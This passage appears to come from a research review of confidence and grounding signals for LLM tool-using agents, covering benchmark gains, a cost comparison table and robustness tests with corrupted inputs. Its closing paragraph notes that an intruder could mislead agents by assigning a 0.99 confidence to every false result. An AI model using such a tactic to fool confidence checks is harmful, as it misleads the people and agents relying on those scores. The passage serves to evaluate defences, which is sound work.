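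The grounding and confidence readings changed Qwen3-32B's F1 by between −0.2 and +4.7 points on four sets of questions, and Mistral-24B's by between −2.7 and +2.8. Agents often needed fewer steps with the readings, but calculating them took a lot of computation. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that require several facts, Qwen3-32B scored 66.0 without the readings and 69.7 with both. It scored 60.4 with grounding alone and 39.2 with confidence alone, because it kept splitting questions and rewriting answers until it ran out of steps. Smaller models did better when they trained with the readings. Qwen3-8B reached 45.6 on HotpotQA, compared with 39.7 after the same training without them.

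Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, get a confidence score from a second model that reads the agent's context and proposed tool call. One version of the score is the probability this model gives to the exact values in the call. Another is its probability of answering "yes" when asked if the call is correct. On hard programming problems, this "yes" probability had an AUROC of 0.83 for identifying correct solutions, compared with 0.60 for the agent's stated confidence. Returning the score to the agent with the tool's result raised task success by 11.9 and 13.7 percentage points on two benchmarks. Where errors gave no visible sign, real scores beat random ones by 7.8 points, so part of the gain may come from receiving any score at all.

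Neither measurement checks whether the tool's output is true. A false passage can fully support a false answer and give it a high grounding score. The proxy model rates the call, so a correct call to a broken tool can also score well.

| Design | What it needs | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-State Engine | Known states, transitions and reading probabilities | Nearly three times the text per game on Tiger |
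| Agent-BRACE | A task with rewards to train on | Training and running two models |
| BeliefMem | A model that can judge the strength of evidence | Extracting and storing several conclusions |
| CALVERT | The model's word probabilities and a checking model | 159% to 247% more computation in four measured settings |
| Proxy confidence | An open model that can judge the calls | One pass of a smaller model per call |

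The tests with corrupted inputs covered different parts of these systems. Liao and colleagues falsified observations and stored memories. Fan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues replaced confidence scores with random values. Chattopadhayay and Halder used noisy readings, but the filter was given the correct error rates, and Vinod and colleagues compared real scores with no scores. Random confidence is also a fairly mild test because its errors have no consistent direction, whereas an intruder could do more harm by giving every false result a confidence of 0.99.
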